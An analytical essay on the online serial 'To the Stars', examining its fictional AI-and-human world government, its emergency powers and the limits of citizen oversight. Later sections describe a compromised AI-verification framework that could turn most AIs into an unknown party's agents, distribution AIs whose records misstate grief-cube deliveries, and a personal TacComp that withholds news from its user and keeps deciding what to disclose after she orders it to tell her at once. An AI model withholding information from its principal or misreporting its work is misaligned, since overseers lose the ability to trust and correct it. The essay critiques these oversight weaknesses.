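# Hieronym's "To the Stars" and its portrait of an AI-governed society

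## The story, its author and its setting

*To the Stars* is an unfinished science-fiction novel that Hieronym, a pseudonymous author, has been publishing free online since September 2011. It is fan fiction that borrows characters and rules from the Japanese animated series *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, which aired earlier that year. Hieronym moves the surviving characters to the second half of the 25th century. Humanity has colonised other star systems, people on Earth no longer die of old age, and a world government called Governance, made up of AIs and heavily enhanced humans, runs an economy in which many goods are free. Humanity is also at war with aliens nobody understands.

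Fanlore's *To the Stars (PMMM story)*, an entry in a wiki about fan culture, gives the start date as 24 September 2011. Hieronym first posted the story on FanFiction.net, a large fan fiction archive, and later also on Archive of Our Own (AO3). The chapters are grouped into volumes, the first titled *Quantum Entanglement*, with an interlude about a side character between one volume and the next. According to TV Tropes' *To the Stars*, a page in a wiki that catalogues storytelling devices, the first interlude follows an inspector at the end of the 21st century, a distant ancestor of the heroine. The story moves slowly, with the first 100,000 words covering a single day. A note at the head of the AO3 version warns that it "is very long and updates slowly" and refers forgetful readers to a wiki with chapter summaries.

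*Madoka Magica Isn't The Same Without Gen Urobuchi* (Morrissy, 2021), on the news site Anime News Network, put the length of *To the Stars* at 806,316 words after an update that June. The story has grown a good deal since. On its Goodreads page, one reviewer had covered it up to chapter 51 in March 2020, and another, Joseph Lawrence, reported on 9 May 2026 having caught up to chapter 75, with more still to come. Hieronym therefore seems to publish about four chapters a year. Fanlore's older figures of 58 chapters and more than 720,000 words average roughly 12,400 words a chapter. At that length, 75 chapters would come to about 930,000 words, a rough estimate of the present total.

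Hieronym is a pseudonym. The writer also keeps a Tumblr blog with background material and answers to readers' questions, and has advised some readers who write their own fiction in the setting. Fans treat some of that fiction as more or less canonical.

### The Incubators' contract

In the original twelve-episode series, written by Gen Urobuchi, a small white creature named Kyubey offers teenage girls a bargain. He will grant a girl any one wish, and in return she becomes a magical girl and fights monsters for the rest of her life. Kyubey belongs to an alien species, the Incubators, who have almost no emotions. *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, a light-hearted post on the forum LessWrong, explains that swings in human emotion create energy out of nothing, which the Incubators harvest to hold off the heat death of the universe. They give the suffering of a few girls almost no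 weight compared with that goal.

The monsters in the series are witches, and the girls learn too late that a magical girl who falls into despair turns into one. At the end, a girl named Madoka uses her wish to abolish that fate, which changes the universe. Hieronym's story starts from this changed universe, where the monsters are demons and a magical girl whose power runs out simply disappears. One character, Akemi Homura, insists that a goddess is waiting for her on the other side, but for centuries her oldest friends believe this is a delusion. A sequel film, *Rebellion*, undid much of the series' ending in 2013, when Hieronym's story was already well under way. According to TV Tropes, Hieronym had already warned that the film would probably not affect the plot, though the story later included a few allusions to it.

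The contract in *To the Stars* keeps the old terms and adds many detailed conditions. An Incubator approaches only girls with "potential", a quality that no human knows how to detect or cultivate, and the girl must truly want what she wishes for. When she makes the wish, the Incubator draws her soul from her body into a soul gem, a jewel that she can wear as a ring. Her body then heals fast and stops ageing when she chooses, and the military keeps cloned replacement bodies for those at the front, but she dies if the gem breaks.

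The gem also fills with corruption, faster when she is miserable. She cleans it with grief cubes, small objects that she gets by killing demons. The cubes absorb the corruption, and the Incubators take away the full ones. A magical girl can therefore live for centuries, as long as she has enough cubes and does not fall into despair. Demons are also dangerous to everyone else. They are robed figures as tall as three men, and they sap the will to live. They move inside a fog called the miasma, which blinds ordinary people and jams the implants in their heads.

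Wishes have few visible limits. TV Tropes cites the opening of chapter 16, where we learn that a wish can change the past and that the most powerful wishes may be those nobody knows about. This matters for anyone reading the story as a political design, because any event may result from a girl's wish instead of a policy or an invention.

### The MSY, the war and Shizuki Ryouko

Magical girls in the anime hunt alone or in pairs and fight each other over territory. In Hieronym's story, an organisation called the Mahou Shoujo Youkai (MSY) put a stop to this. In its early years, Homura made members report every battle in detail, including the number of grief cubes won and spent, and used the figures to push for new territories, teams and tactics. Many members resented her, and at least one founder fell asleep during her presentations on statistics. Within a few years, deaths had fallen so steeply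 that members who met another team hardly ever heard of one, where they had once expected to, and the shared stock of cubes had a large surplus. The MSY then stayed hidden for centuries. By the time of the story, it has owned a fleet of stealth ships and, according to TV Tropes, acted as a secret second government for all of humanity.

About twenty years before the first chapter, the aliens whom humans call Cephalopods attacked without warning or apparent reason. They had better weapons, and even the best human scientists and AIs could not work out how they opened wormholes into human space. The MSY gave up its secrecy to join the defence. At the Battle of New Athens, 100,000 magical girls ambushed the invaders. Homura destroyed an alien fleet even though her gem was already fully corrupted, and she vanished soon afterwards. Sakura Kyouko, one of her oldest companions, took this as proof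 that the goddess was real and founded a religion, the Cult of Hope, which is spreading fast among magical girls.

On top of her original contract, every new magical girl owes the military thirty years of service under conscription acts from early in the war. Her service starts at once, and she may see combat from the age of thirteen. She enters as a second lieutenant, with good pay and the best psychiatric care available. Her parents may visit as often as every two weeks, or never, if the doctors think that better for her. If she completes her service, she can travel and settle wherever she wants. Tomoe Mami, another founder of the MSY, is a field marshal, but only because the MSY demanded a seat, and she tells Kyouko that the officer corps doesn't trust her. As an emergency measure, the MSY has let the government distribute some of the grief cubes, over the objections of members who think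 the two have different interests. The first chapter gives some support to their objections, since Kyouko's auditors find that squads at the front occasionally run out of cubes and die, although the supply computers appear to be working perfectly.

Hieronym's heroine knows the terms of service well, but nothing of the missing cubes. Shizuki Ryouko is fourteen and lives on the forty-second floor of a tower in Mitakihara City with her parents and grandfather. She has no hobby and no wish to acquire one, and she spends a good deal of time looking at the starport. Space is closed to her, since the state reserves it for colonists and the military, and ordinary volunteers must be over a hundred. Then demons attack her and a friend, Simona, in an industrial district. Ryouko turns out to see clearly through the miasma. Mami rescues them both, Kyubey appears, and Ryouko, on the spot and without speaking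 to her family, wishes to leave Earth, explore, and "find my place in this universe". (The reader already knows from an earlier scene that Mami and Kyubey had come to the city looking for a recruit.)

### Rational fiction

Rational fiction describes stories in which people pursue their goals thoughtfully and the consequences follow consistent rules, a standard that the Reddit forum r/rational sets out at length. *Rational Fiction*, a smaller discussion group, emphasises that characters act for good reasons given what they know, and never merely because the plot needs them to.

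Evidence that *To the Stars* belongs to this circle is thin, and most of it comes from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also wrote a guide to the genre that r/rational recommends to aspiring authors. In the comments under *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, one reader recommends Hieronym's story as the inspiration for the government of dath ilan, an imaginary world of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky himself wrote on Twitter that he noticed, while rereading a little of the story, how much his picture of a competent government owed to Hieronym's, including its name. The LessWrong page *dath ilan* describes a single world government called "Governance". This shows that the story influenced one prominent author, but not that the genre's readers claim it as theirs, and neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter put it in the genre.

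The story's content fits the definition fairly well. Homura's statistics and the planning of a commando raid are the sort of thing r/rational's members look for. According to one Goodreads reviewer, AIs first simulate the raid hundreds of times. The soldiers then rehearse it, first with their memories intact and later with altered memories so that they believe each run is the real one. Chapter 29 fits less well, because Madoka appears to Ryouko in a vision and tells her how to use a new power against a hidden alien fleet. The forum's members prefer plots without such rescues, although TV Tropes editors argue that Hieronym had set this one up earlier.

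### Documents and scenes

Hieronym describes this world through invented documents and through scenes. Each chapter opens with epigraphs taken from the story's own official orders, encyclopaedia articles, histories and interviews. The scenes that follow show people living with what the documents describe. Some epigraphs carry a security classification, so the reader sees papers that most of the characters could not. The article on the structure of Governance, which alicemaz's *governance ideology* reprints at length, is one of the encyclopaedia epigraphs.

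One of the two epigraphs that open the first chapter comes from guidelines for middle-school teachers. Teachers may not tell pupils more about the Incubators than the curriculum contains until the pupils are past recruitment age, usually twenty, and a teacher who breaks the rule is fired immediately. The guidelines state, "Silence is your responsibility as a citizen." A few pages later, Ryouko reflects that nobody can enforce the restrictions and that a casual internet search gets round them. She knows about the extraction of the soul and how many girls die before their first leave, but she takes the contract anyway. The epigraph is therefore good evidence of what the state wants, but not of what fourteen-year-olds know.

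In the other epigraph an economic AI recommends immediate cuts to Allocs, the allocations households use to obtain goods that are still scarce. It forecasts that morale will suffer but that "civic unrest will remain nominal", and a committee adopts the plan unanimously. This time the scene matches the forecast. Ryouko's grandfather swears at the news over breakfast, and nobody riots. But a forecast of unrest doesn't measure the private unhappiness in the scene. He is leaving for the war in a week, bored and lonely after his wife left for it too, and his daughter tells him bitterly that the family doesn't need the extra Allocs his enlistment would bring.

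Other documents in the story are themselves unreliable. TV Tropes mentions a documentary about the evacuation of a colony called Lei Fang, where the climate had supposedly become unbearable. People who were there don't remember it being that bad, and the film appears to have been made when Governance wanted an excuse to build up its fleet. Sometimes a document includes its own correction. In an interview from 2146, the computer scientist Vladimir Volokhov credits his breakthrough in making AIs safe to a late night, a lot of coffee and the help of his laboratory's AI. An unnamed editor adds in a footnote that the MSY has closely matched the timing to a wish made that same day.

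Not all the epigraphs are propaganda. The anonymous article on Governance rates the government's success in meeting its own aims as "mixed". Other epigraphs leave a question open. One reader had long believed that human technology in the story should already be able to transfer a mind. In *To the Stars (Puella Magi Madoka Magica)*, a discussion thread on the forum Sufficient Velocity, this reader remarked that one chapter's opening text had only postponed the question.

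The scenes also need careful reading, because much of their exposition comes through Ryouko, who learned it at school. Readers first learn from her why the state makes children sleep at night when adults can take drugs to avoid it. She recalls that each generation should taste the human condition so as not to grow into soulless posthuman monsters, "or something like that".

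## How the government works, according to documents inside the story

At school Ryouko also learned that human history was one long escape from hunger and want, and that people had now reached the end of it. The last part was violent. By the 22nd century, according to TV Tropes' *To the Stars*, machines did nearly all the work on Earth. An elite known as the hyperclass was extraordinarily rich, while the lower class was destitute. In chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, three characters meet in a virtual copy of a 21st-century boardroom, and the narrator says the view from its window would soon include camps of unemployed people seeking refuge in the city, huge public works projects and missile defences. Volokhov's breakthrough, which made AI safer, worsened the problem by speeding up the replacement of workers, presumably because owners could now hand over jobs that they wouldn't have trusted to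 earlier machines.

In the Unification Wars, the hyperclass led the Freedom Alliance against the United Front. Both sides did things that had been unthinkable before the war, and both altered the bodies of their whole populations to help them survive. (People in the story became ageless after researchers found that these alterations already provided almost everything immortality required.) The Freedom Alliance went further than its enemy, and its atrocities so horrified some of its own AIs that they rebelled against their programming and defected to the United Front.

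A history that alicemaz reprints lists what the United Front's Council promised if it could rebuild the world. The general promise was eudaimonia, Greek for human flourishing. Streets would be free of congestion, and violence and crime would end. Project Eden would seek clinical immortality, Project Janus travel faster than light, and Project Icarus free energy from solar satellites. The Council also promised a government "provably aligned with the populace's interests", which would have no ruler and be too shapeless for anyone to attack.

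The motive was only partly generous, because the Council's directors also hoped that grateful citizens would keep the directors' ideology and successor government in place forever. According to TV Tropes, Governance reasons that a war needs two sides, so a second side must never exist again. This makes the proof of alignment very important, since nobody could replace the government if the proof turned out to be wrong.

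### From Representatives to the Directorate

The system is formally called an "AI-mediated Human-interpretable Abstracted Democracy". In the encyclopaedia article that alicemaz reprints, decisions start with the Representatives, each assigned to argue as strongly as possible for a single interest. The interest may belong to a specific group, such as the particle physicists of Mitakihara City, or be abstract, such as science and technology.

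Representatives can merge, directly or through an advisory AI, into a super-Representative with a more general brief. Super-Representatives merge in turn, up to the Directorate. Every Representative below the top belongs to several super-Representatives at once, so the structure isn't a simple pyramid. The physicists' Representative, for example, might belong to one for science and another for the city.

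Committees of Representatives make nearly all the decisions. Some are permanent, such as the Central Economic Committee, and others form to deal with one question. Special supervisory committees, advised by specialist AIs, decide which committee gets a question and who sits on it. To do this, the supervisory committees calculate how much better or worse off the decision would leave each Representative's constituents (its marginal utility). The article omits the details as too complicated, but the people with the most at stake presumably get the seats. A plan for a particle accelerator would then involve physicists and the people living above the site, but not specialists in tea ceremonies.

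At the top, the Directorate creates AI Representatives, appoints human ones and retires both, with advice from the Machine for Allocation of Representation (MAR). A simpler Bureaucracy of lesser AIs and government employees governs cities and smaller places. The committees meet in virtual reality, usually as fast as the computers allow, and most Representatives attend several meetings at once. All this uses an estimated 31 per cent of Earth's computing power.

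The cut in Allocs at the start of *To the Stars* shows part of the process. The AI behind it, the Production and Allocation Machine (PAL), had received new military requirements from another system, MAISL, and had consulted a third, CHAI, for its forecast of unrest. PAL spread the cuts so that the least productive apparently lost most. The CEC, presumably the Central Economic Committee, approved them unanimously under expedited procedures. A unanimous vote is odd for advocates who are supposed to press rival interests, especially on a measure that leaves some of their constituents much worse off than others. This was one decision in wartime, though, and committees may normally argue more.

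### Imitating a technocracy

Many thinkers before Unification wanted a Utilitarian AI Technocracy, in which AIs would work out which policy produces the most welfare and then carry it out. The designers of Governance wanted results "as close as mathematically possible" to that, but through a completely different process. Suppose a plan would reduce the physicists' welfare by three units and raise a neighbourhood's by five. A technocratic AI would approve the plan because the gain is larger than the loss. In Governance, two Representatives argue about it. If they can't agree, they can merge into a mind that cares about both groups, and this mind approves the plan for the same reason.

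The slower route has the advantage that people can follow it, whereas the alternative would be an optimisation problem that no citizen could read. For every decision, an interested citizen can look up the meeting and watch the presentations, the arguments and, occasionally, a virtual fistfight.

The designers also wanted to keep democracy's sensitivity to citizens' welfare, its ability to give them "a sense of empowerment" and its low unrest. They wanted to drop direct voting, which they considered a poor signal of what people want, along with charismatic leaders, special interests and slow procedure. Citizens may feel empowered without having much power, since they can watch a Representative at work but the article mentions no way for them to dismiss one.

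### The human Representatives

Nearly 47 per cent of Representatives are human, and these humans are the most heavily enhanced people alive. They have extensive changes to the cortex, partial backups of their brains and a constant connection to the computing grid, where they store memories and run secondary trains of thought. They can attend several meetings while eating dinner. TV Tropes gives the example of Chitose Yuma, who speaks for the magical girls in government. She opens her birthday presents while talking to Ryouko's mother elsewhere and conducting several meetings.

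Each human Representative works with an advisory AI, which takes over some of the Representative's tasks and watches for corruption or "insufficient dedication". To make sure Representatives stay human enough, Governance regularly tests them against the Volokhov Criterion, which requires them to remain sane, functioning humans when every network connection is switched off. Those who fail undergo partial reintegration into their bodies until they pass.

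The Criterion tests sanity, and a Representative could pass it without being very independent. The advisory AI does part of her thinking and also judges whether she is dedicated enough, so she has good reason to agree with it. The article doesn't describe a similar arrangement for her to monitor the AI.

Ordinary citizens are not allowed to live like this, so the people who administer the rules about staying human are also the largest exception to them. In the first chapter of *To the Stars*, Ryouko explains that citizens' implants have built-in limits on direct mental communication. People have to move their lips to talk, except in long-distance messages, which are deliberately slow. Time in virtual reality is extremely expensive.

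### Core Rights and Governance ideology

These limits belong to Governance ideology, the state's working principles, which it can revise. The Core Rights are stricter, since they bind even the Directorate unless humanity's survival is at stake. According to alicemaz, Hieronym never lists them in full, but they include freedom of religion and the right to leave a colony, an abusive family or an organisation. TV Tropes mentions a colony where Governance stepped in because the rulers were using mind-control devices on the inhabitants. The Core Rights must also restrict execution and summary imprisonment, because the government regains both powers when it suspends those rights.

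Governance ideology allows implants for convenience and safety but bans changes that would take a person too far from ordinary human experience. It also restricts travel and communication between the stars. According to alicemaz, this is meant to keep the colonies culturally different, because Earth had become a monoculture and Governance worried that humanity would be less robust. TV Tropes gives the restrictions on leaving Earth a less noble purpose, which is to push bored centenarians into the army. The first chapter gives this reading some support, since Ryouko recalls that space travel wasn't always so restricted.

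Both explanations may be true, but it is hard for citizens to judge a principle that also supplies the army with soldiers. Governance also breaks its own principles when it needs to. During the war, it has secretly been violating its ban on extreme changes to the body.

### AIs as constituents

The government's constituents are "both Human and True Sentient", so some Representative must defend the interests of AIs with minds of their own. AIs also hold slightly more than half of the Representatives' posts, but this doesn't in itself give them a voice as a group, since an AI Representative may be arguing for physicists. One of the system's three stated aims is to bring AIs and their power into human society without favouring either side.

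It is less clear whether AIs are citizens. The rule for the most extreme emergency requires the approval of 90 per cent of "Human citizens and AIs". This gives AIs a vote but applies the word "citizen" only to humans, and that wording is too small a detail to settle the question.

Sentience matters in this society. According to TV Tropes, the makers of the magical girls' cloned bodies keep them non-sentient to avoid a dispute over clone rights. However, the second version of the TacComp, the tactical computer in a soldier's head, became sentient by accident. If every sentient AI counts as a constituent, Governance gained new constituents as a result.

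### The Emergency Modes

Governance can set aside much of this design in a crisis. The article that alicemaz reprints describes four Emergency Modes. Each is more efficient than the last but restricts civil liberties more.

| Level | Who can invoke it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not specified | All Representatives join an emergency session and give the problem at least some of their computing time. |
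| Two | A majority of the Level One session | The Directorate merges into one super-Representative, called Governance. It contains every Representative, every advisory AI and most military AIs, and holds supreme power. |
| Three | The merged super-Representative | Every citizen joins the military, and a two-way link connects every brain to the nearest network. The Core Rights lapse. The super-Representative takes the name Humanity. |
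| Four | 90 per cent of human citizens and AIs, directly | Every civilian's Emergency Safety Package switches on permanently. |

Only Level One has ever been in force. It began after the aliens attacked Aurora Colony and ended three weeks after the Battle of New Athens. According to the article, Level Two is expected only if an invasion of Earth is imminent, Level Three only if Earth is about to fall, and Level Four only if civilisation is about to end.

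Ordinary people vote only on Level Four, and they need far more than a majority. TV Tropes is wrong that a majority vote of mankind activates the modes. Before Level Four, Representatives could have merged into a single ruler, and that ruler could have suspended the Core Rights, without a popular vote. Level Two would also create the technocracy that Governance was built to imitate, and philosophers in the story debate whether it would be a dictator or a philosopher-king.

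Nothing forces the body to obey orders under Levels Three and Four. The first chapter of *To the Stars* shows how little freedom this may leave. When demons attack Ryouko, her Emergency Safety Package asks whether to activate, and she agrees. It strengthens her legs and lungs, suppresses pain and floods her brain with mood-altering drugs. Once the demons have surrounded her, it calculates that she can no longer survive but could save Simona by sacrificing herself. Ryouko calmly prepares to shield Simona with her body. The package only made a suggestion, but after the drugs wear off, she doesn't know whether she could have made the same choice without them. Level Four would put everyone in this condition permanently.

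The vote on Level Four has a similar problem. If Level Three is already in force, the voters have a network connected to their brains and a government that can execute them. The high threshold of ninety per cent protects them much less when the government asking for their consent has that kind of power over them. The article also gives no procedure for separating the merged minds. According to TV Tropes, people strongly suspect that the Cephalopods once went through a similar change and never reversed it, which would explain why all of them are hostile.

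### Who can check the Directorate

In normal times, the main safeguard is that citizens can review any meeting, but the speed of the meetings makes this difficult. If a committee ran at a hundred times normal speed (an illustrative figure), one eight-hour day would produce 800 hours of argument, which would take a citizen watching eight hours a day more than three months to review. Even by the article's own account, the process requires "enormous abstraction and time dilation", and people can understand it "at least theoretically".

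Journalists or pressure groups could still pick out the important meetings, and the record may deter some misconduct even if few people read it. But it shows what each side gave up only while two Representatives are separate and have to argue in front of the committee. Once they merge, they weigh the same interests inside one mind, where citizens can't follow the bargaining however much of the record they read. The higher a decision goes, the more of the bargaining has probably happened this way. Secrecy leaves another gap, since Governance organises its most sensitive research so that even its own police don't know who benefits.

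A more basic problem is that the Directorate appoints and retires the Representatives who are supposed to restrain it. MAR can only advise. The Directorate could apparently retire a Representative that became a nuisance, and the article mentions no court or election that could reverse the decision.

The best defence of the arrangement is that the Directorate consists of merged Representatives rather than a separate group of rulers, so the interests it might neglect are supposed to be part of its own mind. A Directorate that silenced the physicists would be acting against something it cares about. This could work better than courts and elections, which have to restrain rulers from outside, but only if merging preserves every interest faithfully and the AIs are honest. Governance relies on the Trusted Computing Framework to keep its AIs honest.

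### The Trusted Computing Framework

Volokhov's equations made it possible to build human morals into an AI permanently and verify that they were there. Earlier AIs had no such guarantee. According to TV Tropes, a rogue AI caused deaths or injuries in the Pretoria Scandal. By Ryouko's time, AIs run starships and supply lines, and people trust them almost completely.

Moral AIs are not necessarily obedient, and the defectors from the Freedom Alliance may be the best example. According to TV Tropes, they rebelled against their programming. If their morals came from Volokhov's method, the rebellion was a success for the Framework, though it sounds like a failure, because the AIs followed their morals instead of their owners' monstrous orders. This would also explain why the United Front was willing to share a government with them.

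Much later, the characters discover that an unknown party had compromised the Framework long ago and could turn nearly every AI that humans had built into its agent. This casts doubt on each safeguard in the design. AIs make up just over 53 per cent of the Representatives, and the advisory AIs that watch the human minority for corruption are built on the same Framework. MAR and the specialist AIs that help to choose the committees presumably are too. The Volokhov Criterion would not detect the compromise, because it tests only the humans. Level Two of the Emergency Modes would make things worse by merging the compromised AIs with every human Representative and giving the result supreme power.

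With a common foundation, engineers have to prove only one method sound, and AIs that share the same morals should find it easier to merge and cooperate. But having many AIs check one another adds little safety if they all share the same flaw. A second, independently designed method of verification might have exposed a flaw in the first, though it would have taken more work and made merging harder.

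The missing grief cubes show how hard such a fault would be to find, whatever caused the shortages. Kyouko refuses to believe in a simple malfunction, because computers no longer make mistakes like that. By chapter 14, Yuma has found no fault, but Mami has compared the official delivery records with reports from the front and found that squads received far fewer cubes during the shortages than the records showed. She wants to question the distribution AIs but hesitates, because doing so would reveal what she is looking for.

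## What the scenes show about living with the AIs and the Incubators

Mami's worry about questioning the distribution AIs is unusual. Most people in the story never question an AI about anything important and notice the planning systems only through their results. The cut in Allocs at the start of *To the Stars* is the best example, because Hieronym shows both the order and a family living under it. Thirteen chapters later, Ryouko learns something that changes the scene's meaning.

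### The Alloc cut

PAL, the planning AI, predicts that civilians will soon want more goods than the economy can supply because the military needs more. It recommends a cut for civilians, and also charging Allocs for some goods and services that used to be free. The committee adopts the plan after seeing CHAI's forecast of little unrest.

At breakfast, Ryouko's grandfather Abe complains indignantly, "I thought we lived in the future!" Nobody mentions PAL or the committee, and the conversation soon turns to his enlistment. He hopes to follow his wife, who stopped writing years ago. His daughter says that most recruits die and that his wife no longer loves him. Meanwhile, the food synthesiser has produced inedible mush. Ryouko looks at her corn flakes without interest and leaves to have crêpes at school.

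The scene suggests one reason CHAI was right about the unrest. Abe says he can't be happy on Earth, and the army welcomes people over a hundred who feel that way. The citizens most likely to make trouble therefore tend to leave, so measuring unrest would make Earth look more contented than it is.

In chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, Ryouko realises that her family should never have been short of Allocs. Her parents both still work part-time as researchers, and the household gets a share for her grandmother's military service. Some friends with fewer sources of income have no trouble getting a synthesiser repaired. Her mother admits that they have been saving the Allocs in secret, so she was telling the truth at breakfast when she insisted that "we don't need the Allocs". She explains that unless a family is truly poor, a higher income makes a teenage girl more likely to contract. Her parents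 meant to give Ryouko everything once she was too old for the Incubators.

So the breakfast is poor evidence of how much the cut hurt people. It does show how far two well-informed parents would go to keep their daughter out of the war, although their plan failed. If the mother's statistics are right, the comfort Governance provides to families also increases the number of girls who sign up to fight.

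The rest of Ryouko's day gives better evidence of the cuts. The extra Allocs for certain kinds of work grow every month, and some people are giving up archaeology or tea ceremonies to earn them. Popular musicians who used to give their work away have started asking for donations. At school, all pupils attend Mandatory Session, which teaches basic science and manufacturing in case the war gets much worse. That day they learn how to build light railguns. In such an emergency, the government would tie every family's Allocs to its productivity, and work would no longer be voluntary. Ryouko thinks this has already begun to happen a little.

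### A comfortable life

For the time being, life is very comfortable. Ryouko's father is well over a hundred and looks thirty. Hair cleans and arranges itself, beds make themselves, and a transport is waiting whenever Ryouko leaves home. Synthesised school meals taste the same as a mother's cooking, unless someone in the family cooks by hand as a hobby. Since pupils can load facts straight into their memories, they go to school mainly to meet one another and to find out what interests them. Ryouko's friend Ruiko has just given up theoretical physics because a part of it bored her. She now wants to be a nanoengineer, and is free to change her mind again next month.

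Living space is one of the few things people can't manufacture. The family eats, relaxes and receives visitors in one crowded room, and people rent whole restaurant floors for parties because nobody's flat is large enough. Bigger flats are easier to get outside the cities, but goods cost more there. Governance allows the higher prices because it prefers dense cities, partly for efficiency and partly for surveillance. Parents also need a permit to have a child. Few people can afford pleasure flights into space or time in virtual reality.

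Ryouko has been attending a class in spaceflight engineering for over a week without telling her friends, but the equations bore her. She wants to explore space rather than build ships. She tells Simona, the exchange student who becomes her confidante, that her family is wonderful but that she feels "useless, being here." Simona answers that moving to another country no longer helps, because people now have the same ideas everywhere.

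Two schoolgirls and a grandfather are a small sample, and Ryouko believes that nearly everyone else is happy. But more abundance wouldn't help these three, since they already have most of what Governance promises.

### Recruiting children

The war offers Ryouko a way to be useful. In its early years, girls younger than thirteen, the present minimum age, apparently fought. According to TV Tropes' *Fanfic / To the Stars*, many new girls went straight to the front when the army was short of people, and the military later withdrew those under thirteen for training.

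The state tries to silence parents as well as teachers. Parents break the law if they discourage a daughter from contracting, although according to TV Tropes the authorities almost never enforce this. Recruiters keep the family out of the decision as far as possible, on the grounds that relatives might taint the purity of the wish. Advertising that encourages girls to contract isn't restricted in this way. In a meeting in chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, Yuma demonstrates a new Incubator doll for children, which says, "Make a contract with me and become a magical girl!" She insists that it has to be cute, because these things affect recruitment.

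Mami is more honest than the doll. After rescuing Ryouko from the demons, Mami tells her that a magical girl's life is terrible and that the only consolations are the wish and protecting humanity. She won't stop Ryouko from talking to her parents, but warns that the offer may not come again, and Kyubey then confirms that it won't.

The timing makes this worse, because Ryouko has only just come out of Emergency Mode. Mami has explained that Ryouko's brain is still returning to normal as the drugs leave it, yet nobody suggests that she wait. Ryouko might well have made the same choice a day later, since she had envied magical girls for years, but a doctor who asked a patient in that state to consent to an operation would be behaving badly.

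Once the girls are in the army, it values their lives very highly. In chapter 12 of *To the Stars*, Ryouko learns that a magical girl is worth more to the military than an average company of infantry, so her training will teach her to save herself, even if she has to order her own unit to certain death. Many girls disobey. Ordinary soldiers, who are at least a hundred years old, learn that letting a teenage girl die for them would be shameful, and they follow their training much more faithfully than the girls do. Some disobey orders so that they can die for their commander, and the army has medals for this. Ryouko finds the policy sensible but cruel.

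### Clones and invisible redaction

Ryouko got around the public restrictions so easily that she considers herself something of an expert on magical girls. But in chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, she is horrified to learn from her father that the military grows spare bodies for magical girls, including one with her own genes.

Her mother explains the secrecy. She says the government could manage a public outcry, but the MSY's Mental Health Division predicted that many girls would suffer psychological damage if they knew how disposable their bodies were, and that others would take unreasonable risks. Most girls therefore learn about the clones only when they first wake up in a tank. Even then, the staff sometimes pretend that the tank has healed the old body.

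TV Tropes' less flattering explanation is that the authorities want to avoid public disgust and a campaign for clone rights. Ryouko's mother also isn't impartial. According to TV Tropes' *Characters / To the Stars*, she was once a magical girl, and she started the project that led to the clones after demons destroyed her body. But the danger she describes is plausible, since misery corrupts a soul gem and can kill its owner.

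By the end of the evening Ryouko accepts the argument that the clones have no minds and that girls would die without them. But she has lost a trust she hadn't known she had, that the government would never cross certain lines and her parents would never tell certain lies. Meanwhile, Mami, Kyouko and Yuma have watched a recording of her running away from her father. They note that her psychological profile predicts a recovery and decide not to intervene.

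Ryouko then reads her own military file. Semi-sentient programs normally remove secrets from a document and edit the rest so that it still reads smoothly. The account of her parents' careers looks complete, but it names no projects, colleagues or security clearances. Elsewhere, somebody has openly blocked out passages. Her TacComp explains that editors do this only when they want a reader to know that something is missing.

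The parts that remain legible show that Ryouko is related to the Matriarchies, families of magical girls who act as political blocs within the MSY. She had never heard the term, because nobody may discuss it with people who lack a security clearance. Public databases list one of her great-grandmothers as "unknown", which is a lie. Clearance marks surround every paragraph of the chapter's epigraph, which comes from a history of magical girls, so an ordinary reader's copy would include none of it.

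The public restrictions were weak, which may have made the deeper ones more effective. Ryouko had found so many forbidden facts that she had little reason to suspect another layer of restrictions. Invisible redaction could also undermine the public's right to review the government's meetings. If the same kind of program edits those records, a citizen could watch all of them without knowing whether anything was missing.

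Some people can lift the secrecy whenever they like. At Ryouko's farewell party, a stranger makes eye contact with her, and the short entry her implants supply about the woman suddenly expands. The woman is Kuroi Kana, a founder of the MSY, the commander of its special forces and Ryouko's ancestor.

### Ryouko's TacComp

Ryouko's closest relationship with an AI is with her TacComp. In chapter 12 of *To the Stars*, it tutors her, reciting military doctrine faster than she could read and stopping to let her choose the next topic. Two chapters later, she asks it which file people keep telling her to read. The TacComp already knows they mean her own file and has read it. It had considered mentioning the file, but was waiting to decide until its models of human behaviour were fully online. Ryouko is annoyed and orders it to tell her such things immediately in future. After a rare pause, it acknowledges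 the order in a toneless voice.

The delay was reasonable in itself. The file was likely to upset Ryouko, and an AI that can't yet predict how a person will react has good reason to be careful. But she had just discovered that her government and her parents were keeping secrets for her own good, and the device in her head turned out to be doing the same. She couldn't have objected earlier because she didn't know it was withholding the file.

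Ryouko's order doesn't end this. At the party the next day, the TacComp learns that the girl talking to her parents is her aunt, whom the family has always kept secret from her. It starts to tell Ryouko, then stops mid-sentence. When she asks whether it is hesitating, it answers that it is "processing". It then admits that it considered distracting her so she could hear the news from her family, but decided against it because the aunt had just released the information and so probably wanted Ryouko to have it.

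The TacComp mentions the aunt's wishes but not Ryouko's order. Ryouko gets the news quickly, but only after the TacComp decides she should. An order to tell her "things like this" leaves the TacComp to judge which things qualify, and its new social abilities had come online that same day. Understanding people better gives it more reasons to keep quiet, so the problem may grow as it improves.

Ryouko's AI becomes more of a person as the story goes on. In chapter 14, she already has trouble thinking of it as "it", and it sounds defensive after failing to notice an update to her file. The evidence for later developments comes from the fans who write TV Tropes. They say that it has a dry sense of humour and that both it and Ryouko come to regard it as sentient, which its designers hadn't planned. They suspect that a new version of the Trusted Computing Framework was the cause, but they are guessing.

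The TacComp is named Clarisse after Clarisse van Rossum, a human magical girl and Ryouko's childhood hero. Van Rossum is a historian and one of the oldest magical girls alive, and her wish ensures that she is present at important events. The AI's avatar has her face, with a tattoo by the left eye marking it as an AI's, but speaks in Ryouko's voice. The two TV Tropes pages disagree about who chose the name. According to the characters page, the TacComp chose it, but the other page credits Ryouko. The TacComp would have shown rather more independence by choosing the name than by accepting it.

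Ryouko couldn't simply reinstall Clarisse, her TacComp, because Clarisse runs partly on living tissue and has no known backups. Someone in the Sufficient Velocity thread *To the Stars (Puella Magi Madoka Magica)* argued that even a restored copy would have slightly different neural tissue. According to TV Tropes, for several chapters nobody knows whether Clarisse has a soul or has ceased to exist. She does have one, and Ryouko's soul gem has preserved them both, so they come back to life together. Clarisse therefore has a direct interest in keeping Ryouko alive. But if the new version of the Framework inherited the old one's hidden flaw, an enemy could reach Ryouko through Clarisse, her closest companion.

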